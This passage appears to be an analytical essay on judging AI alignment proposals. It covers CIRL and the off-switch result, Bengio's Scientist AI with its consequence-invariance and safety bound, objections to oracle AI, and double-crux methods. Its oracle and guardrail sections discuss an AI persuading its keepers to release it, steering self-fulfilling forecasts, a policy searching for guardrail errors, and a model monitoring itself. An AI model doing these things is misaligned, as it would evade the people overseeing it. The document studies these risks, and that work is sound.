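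Before the quarrel, Hadfield-Menell had also described his view on the podcast AXRP (2021). He called CIRL "a formalization of a class of assistance games", meaning games in which a machine acts for a person whose goals it doesn't fully know. That fits what he said later, but listeners could not have learned from it that he rejected the other reading. Shah, who was not a co-author of the paper, corrected that reading explicitly in a series of posts for alignment researchers. He wrote that CIRL was not a blueprint that someone could simply implement and be finished, and that its purpose was to clarify what people should be trying to build.

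Russell's 2022 comments support part of Habryka's account. In them, he defended assistance games as a proposal for real machines and said that such a machine would let people switch it off unless it already knew what they would decide. He did not claim that the proposal was complete, and the post reports that he accepted that much work remained. Habryka also quoted a public summary of the off-switch result, which says that a machine has a positive incentive to allow shutdown "if and only if" it is uncertain about the human objective. This summary omits the condition about the person's judgement. In the earlier example, a robot facing someone who chose at random would be just as uncertain but would still act at once.

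### Which criticisms survive

A critic who objects to the 2016 paper that "CIRL doesn't solve alignment" has made a false match. The paper defines a problem, but the critic has mistaken it for a familiar kind of solution, a machine that is safe because it is uncertain about its own goals, and rejected it for not being one. The complaint that nobody knows how to make a modern neural network play the CIRL game rests on the same mistake. This would be a serious problem for a plan to build CIRL machines, and Shah gave it as his main reason for not working on such algorithms, but he still recommended the framework as a way to think.

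A more interesting objection appears in the LessWrong discussion *Is CIRL a promising agenda*. A commenter there explains one critic's hostility by saying that CIRL leaves out the hard part, which is getting from observations of a person to a correct model of what she wants. The paper takes such a model as given. This objection is fatal to CIRL as a solution but only raises a doubt about it as a framework, because a framework can leave a hard problem unsolved and still help people see where it is. Hadfield-Menell thought the practical lesson was that anyone proposing an alignment solution should be able to explain how the machine keeps an appropriate degree of uncertainty about its goals. Habryka thought goal uncertainty was a confused idea in most contexts, but the two mostly didn't argue about this, though it could have been useful.

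The objection from fully updated deference holds on either reading, at least against the off-switch paper. Hadfield-Menell is right that theorists make progress by studying false assumptions, and pointing out that the assumptions are false does not reveal a mistake in the theorem. But he and his coauthors also conclude from the theorem that suitably uncertain machines are safer designs. If a machine can disable its off switch and still learn about people, that conclusion needs a further argument, even if the model is called a framework.

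The danger of wrong starting assumptions also remains. If the machine's list of possible goals leaves out the true one, more observation may only make it confident in a bad substitute. Hadfield-Menell objected that a 2018 critique by Ryan Carey raised this kind of error as though Hadfield-Menell's earlier work had neglected it, when he and a coauthor had studied robots with a mistaken model of the human. If so, Carey should have described the literature more fairly, but that doesn't remove the danger.

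Critics were entitled to respond to Russell's public claims. But they were wrong to present those responses to Hadfield-Menell as objections to his paper, and to keep doing so after he told them he agreed.

### How author acceptance can fail

When coauthors differ, one of them will accept a summary that another would correct. The remedy is to write a restatement for each and put a name and a text on it:

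In Hadfield-Menell's account of the 2016 CIRL paper, CIRL defines a game in which a robot helps a person whose goals it does not know. He says researchers can use it to state and compare alignment ideas, but that it is not a design for a safe machine.

In 2022, Russell wrote about assistance games, saying that designers should build machines that are unsure what people want and learn it from what people do. He said such a machine will let people switch it off if it starts with a broad enough range of possible goals.

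Neither Russell nor Hadfield-Menell has approved these drafts, which are based on what each has said in public. A critic who compared them could raise fully updated deference as an objection to Russell's claim and ask Hadfield-Menell a different question.

Critics can notice a gap between a paper and its publicity when they quote a book or an interview and the author keeps replying with the paper. Habryka wanted to judge ideas by everything their authors had said about them, while Hadfield-Menell wanted people to judge the paper by the paper. Both approaches are reasonable if the critic names the text and version they are judging. Objecting to the conclusion of the off-switch paper avoids the confusion that objecting to "CIRL" invites. Hadfield-Menell accepted that people may criticise a blog post for overselling a sound method. He also mentioned that he had never read Russell's popular book,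 so he could not say whether it matched their paper.

When authors correct a misreading only in private, new people keep making it. Anyone who receives such a correction should ask the author's permission to post it where the misreading circulates. Chan and Habryka each guessed that a post good enough to change the discussion would have taken 20 to 30 hours, and Chan thought it would have had to apply CIRL to proposals that LessWrong readers already cared about. Shah published a clarification of what CIRL was for, but the misreading persisted, which suggests Chan was right.

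Authors may also accept a summary because it flatters them. "CIRL shows that machines should be uncertain about human goals" would probably please both Russell and Hadfield-Menell, but it leaves out everything in dispute. Quick approval of a summary that mentions no limits is a warning sign. The critic can add the claim the authors would least like that the text still supports, such as "The off-switch result may fail if the robot can learn about the person in some other way", and see whether they still accept the summary.

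An author facing criticism may instead narrow the claim. Someone in Habryka's position could reasonably suspect that "it was only a framework" was a retreat, and could check by reading what was written before the criticism. The 2016 abstract already offered a definition, so Hadfield-Menell had not changed his position on this point. If he used the same defence for the claim that CIRL gives machines an incentive to accept correction, that would be a retreat. When authors do revise a claim, critics should judge the old and new versions separately and give credit for the revision.

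Some authors don't take part in the discussion. Hadfield-Menell stayed away from LessWrong, and he believed that critics came to him because Russell was busy and a graduate student was easier to reach. When the person answering isn't the person who made the claim, the critic can restate the claim from the published text, ask an informed colleague of the authors to check the restatement, and note that the authors have not seen it. A colleague cannot accept a summary on their behalf but can catch mistakes in it. One evening's conversation with Filan corrected Habryka's reading of the off-switch paper, which days of argument with its first author had not done.

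## Listing the predictions that separate the proposal from the older idea

Critics who cannot reach the people who wrote a proposal, or who get different answers from them, can still check whether it matches an older idea by asking what would turn out differently if it didn't. If the proposal is only the older idea under another name, it should produce the results people have learned to expect from that idea. If the two differ in a way that affects the verdict, the difference should eventually show up in a training record or an experiment. A separating prediction states in advance what that difference would be.

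### The procedure

The critic needs the published texts but nobody's cooperation:

1. Choose one text to stand for the older idea, and write down its title and date.
2. List the standard objections to that idea and the premises each one needs.
3. Ask whether each premise is true of the new design, and note the passage that settles it.
4. Where a premise fails or is doubtful, write down what people should observe if the authors are right, and what they should observe if the proposal is only the older idea.
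5. Say how somebody could make the observation, and when.
6. If nothing separates the two, let the match stand for now.

The choice of text in step 1 can decide the result, because "oracle AI" covers several designs. *Thinking inside the box* (2012) is about controlling an oracle that already exists. Some later researchers tried to change the oracle's incentives instead, for example by having it choose its answer as if nobody would read it. Bengio and colleagues contrast containing a finished superintelligence with training a system that is unlikely to develop preferences. This contrast is fair to the 2012 paper but weaker against the later designs, and they acknowledge taking inspiration from one proposal for disconnecting an AI from the effects of its answers.

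In step 4, the predictions from the two readings have to differ. A high score on a forecasting benchmark wouldn't separate Scientist AI from an oracle, because any good oracle would score well too. A test of whether the system can tell "somebody claimed this" from "this is true" wouldn't separate them either, though it would separate Scientist AI from a chatbot that imitates people.

Step 6 includes the words "for now" because proposals change. A critic who followed these steps with Bengio's 2023 blog post would have found little to separate its proposal from tool AI, and would have been right to keep the match. The later papers added the details needed to make a prediction that separates the two. Someone who already knows both texts could probably list the predictions in an afternoon, though running the experiments to test them might take months.

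### What the standard objections assume

The best-known worry about an oracle is that it will persuade its keepers to release it. This assumes that the oracle has a goal its keepers don't share, and that its answers give it a way to achieve that goal. The second assumption is true of Scientist AI, since people will read its answers and act on them, but Bengio and his co-authors dispute the first.

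Critics were still overlooking this in October 2026, three months after the latest version of the proposal came out. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives Scientist AI as a prominent example of an oracle, then cites the 2012 paper for the point that isolation offers little safety if the AI is misaligned with its users. That is true, but the proposal is an argument that such misalignment is unlikely, so on this point the paper wrongly equates the proposal with the older idea. It also asks whether a single oracle could stay the only one, and who should have access to such a powerful resource. Those questions apply to Scientist AI as much as to any other oracle, because they don't depend on the system's goals.

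### Consequence-invariance

A different objection concerns how developers train an oracle. Suppose a regulator publishes an oracle's forecast of whether a shaky bank will collapse. If the forecast is 50%, some depositors leave and the bank collapses half the time. If it is 99%, everyone leaves and the bank collapses 99% of the time. Both forecasts are accurate once published. But if developers train the oracle on the outcomes of its forecasts with the standard logarithmic penalty, the average penalty is 0.69 for the 50% forecast and only 0.06 for the 99% forecast. Training therefore favours the forecast that makes collapse almost certain, because a near-certain outcome is easier to predict.

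Bengio and colleagues try to remove this incentive with a requirement they call consequence-invariance. Training may not reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what happens, or what anyone expects to happen, when people use its answers. This covers the training objective, the rule for updating the predictor and the rule for choosing which saved version to keep. The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers. Developers may record those effects and add them to the dataset for a new training run, as ordinary evidence about the world. But a company that deployed ten predictors for a month and kept the one its customers liked best would violate the requirement, even if each training run had followed it.

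There is also a mathematical definition. Let σ be a reshuffling of possible futures that leaves the past alone and preserves the probability that each event had before the system saw any data. A predictor *Q* is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

*Q*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(σ*y* | σ*x*)

where *Q*(*y* | *x*) is the probability it gives to *y* in context *x*. In other words, it treats two futures alike if nothing in the past or in the starting assumptions distinguishes them. Bengio and his co-authors prove that the ideal answer, the probability a perfect reasoner would reach from the data, has this property. They don't demand it of a half-trained predictor, which will make lopsided errors. They require only that the training process treat a predictor and its reshuffled counterpart symmetrically.

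In the example, a number moves one step left or right at a time, and the published forecast influences the direction. Left and right are mirror images, so an invariant predictor that pushes the number one way at position *z* must push it equally hard the other way at −*z*. The predictor therefore cannot steer the number to +5 from both sides, because it would also have to steer the number to −5. But it can hold the number at zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

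The example also shows a condition that critics should examine. The property prevents steering only when some reshuffling swaps the target for a different, equally likely outcome. Bengio and his co-authors call this a critical caveat and leave it for later work. A number on a line has an obvious mirror image, but it is hard to say what the mirror image of "the AI avoids being shut down" would be. For harms like that, the informal rule about training signals probably offers more protection than the symmetry.

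### The safety bound

Training that never rewards steering might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The theorem in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues limits the chance of this to at most *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>, where the two factors are the *C* and *R* from the earlier restatement.

"Dangerous" has a specific meaning here. The designers name a harm and set a limit. A predictor is dangerous if releasing its answers through the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that harm by more than the limit, compared with releasing nothing. (The log-odds of an event are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen.)

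*R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band of untrained predictors with about the same training loss, which measures distance from the ideal answers. *C*<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which training can multiply a band's dangerous share. At every stage of training, the dangerous share of each band, and therefore the average over all bands, is at most *R*<sub>shell</sub> × *C*<sub>bad</sub>.

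The proof takes only a few lines, so the strength of the argument depends almost entirely on whether the two quantities are small. If one untrained predictor in a million is dangerous but training makes the dangerous ones a million times more likely, the theorem shows only that the probability is at most 1.

Bengio and his co-authors use the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to illustrate why *R*<sub>shell</sub> might be tiny. They suppose that the guardrail would have to misjudge 100 critical messages per user to cause severe harm to 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 errors would be 0.01<sup>10,000</sup>, or 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

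They note that this is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. But the illustration is persuasive because it does assume independence. Suppose one misconception, such as the belief that losing touch with friends is harmless, led a predictor to misjudge all 10,000 messages. If 1% of predictors shared it, about 1% would be dangerous. A critic can raise this objection without supposing that the predictor is scheming. The paper's appendix allows for a similar problem, since dangerous predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the training loss. Defenders of the proposal could reply that good training data should correct such a misconception. That may be true, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

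The theorem also assumes that someone has sensibly chosen the harm and the limit. The guardrail can keep even an ideal predictor within that limit only if many individually acceptable answers don't add up to something unacceptable. If a thousand answers each raised the log-odds of a harm by 0.01 and the effects added up, the log-odds would rise by 10, multiplying the odds by about 22,000. According to the paper, designers must check or assume that this won't happen.

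### What would separate the two

The training record is the easiest thing to check. If developers have built Scientist AI as described, an auditor should find no step that rewards, penalises or selects a predictor for what happened after people used its answers. Records of those events may appear in the dataset for a later training run, but only as ordinary evidence. If the developers have instead built an oracle rewarded for how its forecasts turn out, the auditor should find such a step. An auditor could do this check as soon as LawZero lets one inspect a training run, though passing it would show only that the developers followed the described training method.

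An experiment could show whether the recipe makes any difference. Bengio and colleagues suggest building small artificial cases in which a forecast affects its own outcome and including them in the training data. Researchers could turn the bank example into a similar test by rewarding one small predictor for how its published forecasts turned out, training another by the proposed method, and comparing them when several forecasts would be self-fulfilling. The rewarded predictor should drift towards forecasts that make the world easier to predict, while the other should correctly describe the effect of each possible announcement without drifting. If both drifted, the test would count against the claimed difference from a rewarded oracle, and if neither did, the test was too easy to reveal a difference. Small models would be enough for a first attempt, though a good result wouldn't guarantee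 the same behaviour in a far more capable system.

The proposal also includes a test of the bound. Researchers would train many predictors from random starting settings, sort them by loss and search narrow bands of loss for dangerous ones, especially the bands where training tends to end up. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but finding none would be much weaker evidence for it, because the researchers might have searched badly. Neither *C*<sub>bad</sub> nor *R*<sub>shell</sub> can be computed directly in practice.

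*R*<sub>shell</sub> describes untrained predictors, but an untrained network almost never has a low loss, so nearly all the low-loss predictors that researchers can examine will be trained ones. If a high proportion of these were dangerous, the critic would know that the product of the two terms is large, but not which term is responsible. This limitation works in the critic's favour, because a verdict on safety depends only on the product.

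Another test in the paper's appendix concerns only *C*<sub>bad</sub>. Researchers would compare predictors with about the same loss and check whether the signals that guide training, such as gradients, reveal which ones are dangerous. If so, training could accidentally move towards the dangerous predictors. The 2012 idea is a plan for containing a finished oracle and includes no claims about how training selects a predictor, so the results would be evidence only about Scientist AI.

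### Which objections carry over

The table sorts the main objections to oracle AI by what happens to them when a critic applies them to Scientist AI.

| Objection to an oracle | What it assumes | Applied to Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|
| It will persuade its keepers to release it | It is a finished system with goals of its own | Lapses as stated, because the design does not rely on confining such a system |
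| It will steer events to make its forecasts come true | Developers reward it for how its forecasts turn out | Lapses if developers follow the training rule |
| It may develop hidden goals anyway | Training can produce goals that nobody rewarded | Undecided; depends on *C*<sub>bad</sub> and *R*<sub>shell</sub> |
| It may know of dangers that it does not report | Its answers need not reflect everything it has learned | Undecided; the authors claim only a partial remedy |
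| It will fall behind systems that gather their own data | Acting in the world improves learning | Undecided |
| Something has to choose among self-fulfilling answers | Forecasts affect what they describe | Carries over, but to the surrounding software |
| Answers that are safe singly may do harm together | The filter checks one answer at a time | Carries over as a condition that designers must check |
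| People will misuse it | It gives useful answers to people with bad aims | Carries over; outside the guarantee |
| People will build agents from it | The conversion is easy | Carries over; outside the guarantee |
| Others will build oracles too | One success shows that more are possible | Carries over; outside the guarantee |

The objections that an oracle would deceive its operators or manipulate the future are the ones most specific to oracles, and neither applies to Scientist AI. A critic who rejects Scientist AI for either reason has probably mistaken it for an oracle. Both objections could apply again, however, if the search for dangerous predictors found many of them.

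The objection about self-fulfilling answers still applies, but in a different form that affects the verdict. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, counts Scientist AI among "non-agentic oracles" and imagines a founder who asks one how likely her company is to succeed. An answer of 10% or 90% would make itself true, and so would 80%, though precariously. Whichever number the oracle picks, it decides something about her company on grounds she never gave it. A capable system could use its freedom to choose among these answers to get outcomes it preferred.

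In the design by Bengio and his co-authors, the predictor only estimates what would follow from each possible announcement. The surrounding software then picks one by written rules that people can audit, such as preferring the answer with the lowest predicted risk of harm. Heitzig points out that the problem of several valid answers therefore arises in the software. That looks like an improvement, since a written rule is easier to read than a preference hidden in a neural network.

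He also proposes his own rule, which is to report a set of probabilities fixed by a mathematical definition. In his worked version of the founder's question, one such definition gives the whole range from 10% to 90%, an honest answer but of little use to her. Another gives mostly low values and leaves out the optimistic answers. Somebody still has to choose the definition, and a critic can reasonably ask who should.

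The objection that the proposed system would fall behind agents is undecided, partly because the proposal now includes a reply. Bengio and colleagues would let the surrounding software search databases, run simulations and use other tools, as long as this helps answer the current question more accurately and never trains the predictor to steer the world. Experiments are needed to measure how much of an agent's advantage this recovers. A fair comparison would give both kinds of system the same computing power and the same problems, including some that require new data.

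Although LawZero leaves deliberate misuse outside the guarantee, the guardrail may still help with it. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that answering would cause harm, and the system withholds its answer. But the guardrail offers no protection if the user controls the software and can switch it off.

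The standard objection to tool AI is that people will build agents from it, and LawZero's own research plan is to build agents from its predictor. The theorem does not cover those agents, so anyone who cites it as evidence that they will be safe has missed a way in which the proposal matches the older idea.

### Proposals that predict nothing

Some alignment proposals, like CIRL, are frameworks for describing a problem and don't predict any result. A critic who demands a separating prediction will find none and may wrongly conclude that the framework is an older idea in new notation. It makes more sense to ask which questions people can answer with the framework that they couldn't before, and which design choices it would change.

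The definition of consequence-invariance is a small framework, since it yields no predictions until somebody trains a system. A developer can use it to ask whether a training rule treats a predictor and its reshuffled counterpart alike, and "keep the oracle in a box" doesn't help with this. A developer who takes the definition seriously will also not choose between saved versions of a predictor by how well their forecasts turned out after release, which might otherwise seem like good practice.

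Even if a framework's supporters can restate every familiar problem in their own terms, critics have good reason to treat it as the older idea until those supporters can name a question it has helped to answer or a design that someone would build differently because of it.

### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

Finding separating predictions can be hard, even for people who know each other's views well. In late 2021, the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated at length in writing how suddenly AI would transform the world. Christiano expected several years of visibly accelerating growth first, while Yudkowsky expected a much more abrupt change. They looked for events on which they would give different odds, but both views were consistent with much the same events over the next few years, when a prediction would have been most useful.

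The best-known question they found was whether an AI would be capable of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano gave this less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%. Christiano also gave less than 4% to an AI solving the hardest of the six problems, and he had a rule for deciding which problem was hardest. In a February 2022 LessWrong post, he set out the terms and said that a gold medal would raise his probability of an abrupt takeoff from about 30% to about 50%.

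In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Both solved five problems and failed on the sixth, which counted as the hardest under Christiano's rule. Yudkowsky therefore did better at forecasting the medal, but Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem was correct.

Yudkowsky had thought an AI gold medal at least twice as likely as Christiano had, so the medal should double the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's view. Someone who gave that view a 30% chance would move to about 46%, close to what Christiano had said he would do. If no AI had won gold, the same person would have moved only from 30% to about 28%, because both men thought that outcome likely. Before choosing a prediction, a critic can do this calculation for each possible result to see whether any would change their view much.

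The calculation works only if the two numbers came from the two theories, which is doubtful here. A person could expect smooth economic growth from AI and also think, from knowing more about automated mathematics, that an early gold medal was quite likely. The medal was clearer evidence about whether Christiano or Yudkowsky had made the better forecast than about whether change would be gradual or sudden. Still, two people who had argued at length wrote down numbers and accepted a result, and Christiano had said publicly what losing would mean to him.

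### Two theories of consciousness

Neuroscientists have tried a far more elaborate version of this check. In April 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories set up to be neutral between two leading theories of consciousness, published a test of them in *Nature*. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely through a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, and the theory's supporters expect to find the basis of consciousness mainly towards the back of the brain.

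Supporters of both theories helped design the experiments. Before anyone collected data, they and the consortium registered what each theory predicted and how they would interpret the possible results. The researchers then showed 256 people images such as faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and recorded their brain activity with three methods.

Integrated information theory predicted that activity and synchronisation at the back of the brain would last as long as an image stayed on the screen. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front when the image appeared and another when it vanished. The researchers found activity at the back that lasted as long as the image, but not the sustained synchronisation. At the front, they found information about what kind of thing people were seeing, but less about details such as which way a face was pointing, and they generally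 did not find the second burst. Each theory got some things right but failed on a prediction that its supporters had agreed to in advance.

The project took about seven years from its first planning meeting to publication, and the Templeton World Charity Foundation committed about $5 million to it. It did not bring the two sides together. The consortium presented early results in June 2023, and in September of that year, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected partly to news coverage that treated the theory as a leading one. They also argued that the experiments had tested predictions that came from particular supporters and did not follow from the theory's central claims.

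That last complaint applies to any list of separating predictions, whether or not "pseudoscience" is a fair word. If nobody has shown that a prediction follows from the theory, supporters can keep the theory when the prediction fails, and opponents can dismiss the result when it succeeds. Critics of an alignment proposal cannot spend seven years on a test, but they can write beside each prediction the premise it comes from. Then, if a small Scientist AI did drift towards the easier forecast in the bank experiment, Bengio and his co-authors would have to give up the claim that their training rule removes the incentive, or show which part of the rule the experimenters had left out.

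## Finding the claims on which the disagreement turns

A separating prediction can come true without changing anyone's mind. An audit might show that LawZero never rewarded its predictor for the effects of its answers, but a critic who rejects Scientist AI because they think people will misuse it would have no reason to reconsider. Before anyone spends months on a test, the critic should work out which claims their verdict depends on. The best-known method for finding these claims, called cruxes, was designed for two people in conversation, but a critic can do much of it alone.

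### The double crux procedure

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that taught reasoning skills at workshops, developed the method for two people who disagree. They look for a more specific claim that they also disagree about, where each would change their mind on the main question if they changed their mind about the claim. In CFAR's example, one person supports school uniforms because she thinks they make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes. The other opposes uniforms and thinks this is wishful thinking. If she would drop her support on learning that uniforms have no such effect, and he would accept uniforms on learning that they do, they have found a double crux.

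CFAR's handbook gives five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. It may be only a difference in confidence, such as 60% against 90%.
2. Make it specific by defining terms and choosing a test case. Where possible, ask what somebody should do, since this is easier to settle than what they should believe.
3. Look for double cruxes. Each person can list their own cruxes and compare lists, or they can search together by saying what would make them stop believing something.
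4. Imagine the shared claim turning out each way, and check that both people really would change their minds.
5. Repeat, starting from the claim just found, until there is something to look up or test.

Duncan Sabien, in *Double Crux*, counts the technique as a success once both people accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about the facts. They might agree, for instance, that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying, and not otherwise. He warns that the technique "has yet to receive formal study".

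Dan, another member of CFAR, thought the method worked best for people who have to act on the answer, such as two founders deciding what their company should work on. In his examples, each person is one of the other's best sources of information, and neither has yet worked out their reasons in detail. A reviewer deciding whether to recommend funding also has to act on the answer, but a proposal's authors have usually already explained their reasons in a paper.

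Critics looking for the source of a disagreement can easily forget to consult the paper. A reader of Sabien's text complained that several practitioners of double crux had searched their own beliefs for an answer when they needed outside knowledge. The reader compared them to people who know no medicine arguing about whether a surgeon is cutting correctly instead of opening a textbook.

### A version for one reviewer

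CFAR also describes a "weak version" for someone whose opponent has never heard of the method. That person asks what the other sees that they don't, and explains what would prove their own beliefs wrong. A reviewer can adapt this to a written proposal:

1. Write the verdict in one sentence, naming the older idea.
2. Complete the sentence "I would stop treating this proposal as the older idea if ...".
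3. Imagine learning that the condition is met. If you would still call the proposal the older idea, cross the condition out and look for the real one.
4. Look for the answer in the proposal.
5. If the text doesn't settle it, send your claim to the authors. Ask whether they dispute it, and whether their own view depends on it.
6. Publish the crux and their answer with the verdict.

For Scientist AI, a reviewer might write, "I would stop treating this as tool AI if its safety did not depend on keeping it from acting." The 2026 paper meets this condition at step 4, because Bengio and colleagues base their safety argument on how the predictor is trained. The reviewer would then have to withdraw the claim that the two ideas match, or admit that it rested on something else.

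The condition in step 2 has to be more specific than the verdict. As one LessWrong commenter pointed out, any two people who disagree have a double crux in a degenerate sense, since each would change their mind about the main claim if shown to be wrong about it. If a reviewer writes "I would stop calling this tool AI if it weren't tool AI", the authors have nothing to answer. A condition that combines every consideration the reviewer can think of is nearly as useless.

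If the authors dispute the claim, the reviewer knows what to investigate. If they concede it, the proposal still counts as a match for the older idea, and the review can be short. If they say the claim doesn't matter to them, then only the reviewer's verdict depends on it. The claim is still worth publishing, because other readers can see what would overturn that verdict.

A reviewer working alone can still get much of the benefit of Double Crux. In *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*, CFAR's Eli Tyre attributes about 60% of the method's power to being specific, which doesn't require a partner.

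### Cruxes about sameness and cruxes about merit

A reviewer can correctly identify a claim that the disagreement depends on but misjudge whether it affects the proposal's novelty or its merit. To check, the reviewer can suppose they are wrong about the claim and ask whether the proposal would then be a different idea or only a better or worse one.

Whether Scientist AI is the same idea as tool AI depends on the claim "Scientist AI is safe only while it cannot act." If that claim is false, the two designs differ in a way that affects the verdict, whether or not Scientist AI works. The claim "Training will rarely produce a dangerous predictor" is about whether the design works. If it is false, Scientist AI is a new idea that fails, and calling it tool AI would lead its designers to fix the wrong part of the plan.

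The objection that "people could easily turn it into an agent" is harder to classify. It was a strong objection to Karnofsky's tool, but turning the system into an agent is the plan for Scientist AI. The reviewer also needs to ask whether the old objection still defeats the proposal on its merits.

### Would the agent keep the guarantee?

The claim in dispute is this:

> If developers turn an honest predictor into an agent by asking it which action would achieve a goal, the agent keeps the predictor's safety guarantee.

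After telling Wiblin in the 80,000 Hours interview that he meant to do this, Bengio described what could go wrong.

Neural networks make mistakes, and a search for the highest-scoring action is also a search for actions that the network has misjudged. Suppose a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000. It will almost certainly stop a single harmful proposal. But if a program tries 10,000 harmful variations and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

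1 − 0.9999<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 63%

With 50,000 variations it is over 99%. The figures are only illustrative, but they show why a guarantee for the predictor might not carry over to the agent. The 2026 theorem covers only harms that require many coordinated errors, and an agent that searches hard enough may need only one error to cause harm.

In Bengio's version of the problem, the policy, the part of a system that chooses actions, is much smarter than a separately trained guardrail. The policy could get past the guardrail by finding cases it misjudges, as jailbreaks do with a chatbot's safety training. He called such a contest, when completely adversarial, "hopeless" for the guardrail.

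He proposes that the same developers train both parts as a single network that answers different questions. They would train it so that the policy does not push hard towards actions where the harm estimate is unreliable. The network would also estimate how reliable its answers are, so that the system could refuse questions it was likely to get wrong.

Bengio said the formal guarantee doesn't depend on those estimates of trust. It comes from an argument like the one for the predictor, and he expects the agent to have a similarly tiny chance of achieving a goal that is both challenging and harmful.

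A reviewer can examine the proof for the predictor, but for the agent they have mainly this spoken outline. In April 2026 Bengio said he had begun working on the agent more recently and hadn't talked much about it. The theorem in the July paper does not cover the agent.

A critic could object that the network will make some errors with high confidence. Estimates of trust help when the network's confidence is low, but a search will do best with actions about which the network is confidently wrong. Bengio and colleagues argue that with enough computation the chance of meeting a confident error vanishes. This is less reassuring if the agent chooses which questions to ask, since it may favor the ones that the network gets confidently wrong.

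Using one network for both jobs also gives up some independence. Later in the interview, Wiblin wondered why Anthropic would trust its Mythos model to monitor itself if it did not trust Mythos. He thought a Scientist AI would at least be an independent judge, and Bengio agreed. But an agentic Scientist AI would be judging its own actions. Bengio could reply that his network would be honest and Mythos might not be. That is a good reply to the worry about deception, but an honest network can overlook a harm when it proposes an action and overlook it again when it checks that action.

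A published theorem for agents should shift the critic's view if its assumptions allow for a search over many actions. Researchers could run an experiment sooner. They could build a simulated world in which they know which actions are harmful, let small agents consider 10, 1,000 or 100,000 possible actions, and count the harmful ones that the guardrail approves. They would also have to count the useful tasks the agents complete, because an agent that refuses everything would look safe.

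If harm rose with the amount of search when developers trained the policy separately, but stayed flat when they trained both parts together, the critic should move toward Bengio's view, and Bengio should move toward the critic's if harm rose in both cases. Bengio didn't say in the interview what result would change his mind, so a reviewer would have to ask him before calling this a double crux.

Whether the claim is a crux also depends on the decision. If the question is whether Scientist AI can replace the agents that companies are now building, the claim is a crux for Bengio, who needs a safe agent to offer them, and probably for a critic who follows Gwern in thinking that only agents can compete. But if the question is whether to fund LawZero's guardrail, Bengio could lose the whole argument about agents and still recommend the guardrail, which would check other companies' systems and,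 he hopes, gain time.

The first agents may lack the mathematical guarantee. Bengio told Wiblin that it applies only to networks trained from scratch, not to existing models fine-tuned with his method, though he thinks fine-tuning this way may still make a model more honest. A reviewer assessing a fine-tuned prototype should therefore ask for measurements of its behaviour, because a theorem about the ideal version might not hold for the prototype.

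### How often double cruxes exist

The main objection to the method is that most disagreements don't depend on one claim. Lewis (2017) argued in *Contra double crux* that when reasonable people disagree on a hard question, each usually relies on many considerations. For example, an atheist who decided that the existence of evil was no evidence against God would probably remain sceptical for other reasons, and a believer who came to think it was strong evidence might still believe.

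A crux can also matter more to one side than to the other. Gregory Lewis bet Carl Shulman money on the quality of research at MIRI, the institute whose staff had criticised CIRL. Lewis expected to change his mind substantially if he lost, but thought Shulman might lose and still have a favourable view.

Lewis suspected that double crux gets its benefits from the habits it requires, such as collaborating and being willing to change one's mind. He preferred the way he had seen able philosophers argue. Each offers the considerations that most affect their confidence, and they discuss the most influential first, moving on when a topic stops being productive. This approach would suit a critic who doubts Scientist AI for several reasons: the labelling method is unfinished, the full system would cost billions, and nobody has shown that the agents would be safe. Answering one of those doubts might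 raise the critic's confidence in the proposal without changing their overall judgment.

CFAR's teachers conceded much of this. In *The Basic Double Crux pattern*, Tyre, who has taught the method more than anyone else at CFAR, half agrees with people who say that the underlying habits matter and the framework does not. A CFAR teacher who replied to Lewis accepted that people often fail to find a double crux, but said they can make progress without one because single cruxes are very useful.

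The same teacher thought cruxes were more common than Lewis supposed, and gave a deliberately simple example. Someone may have many reasons to believe that falling objects accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared, including textbooks and school experiments. If she learned she was on the moon, all those reasons would become irrelevant at once, though none would be false.

In a later discussion, a CFAR instructor guessed that a belief has a single crux perhaps a third of the time. A commenter calculated that if two people's cruxes were independent, both would have a single crux in about 10% of disagreements, and they would share it in perhaps 5%. The instructor said that 5% sounded about right. That rate is far below the 40–70% at which one defender of the technique had said he would value it highly.

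Yet another LessWrong post reports that CFAR instructors said they had always found a double crux when they looked for one, though it sometimes took more than five hours. Both reports could be true if people rarely search for that long. A sceptical commenter suggested that a student who admires the teacher might also invent a crux, and that student and teacher would then both count the exercise as a success. The instructor found this plausible but said he had tried to allow for it. All these numbers are impressions, and nobody seems to have counted systematically.

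Disputes about whether a proposal repeats an older idea may have cruxes more often than disputes about religion do. For example, a critic may hold several objections to Scientist AI that all assume it is safe only while confined. If that assumption is wrong, those objections all fail. People can also often check such an assumption by reading the paper, which takes well under five hours.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's study

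The Forecasting Research Institute ran the most careful test of whether cruxes resolve a disagreement about AI. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reported the results, and a version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

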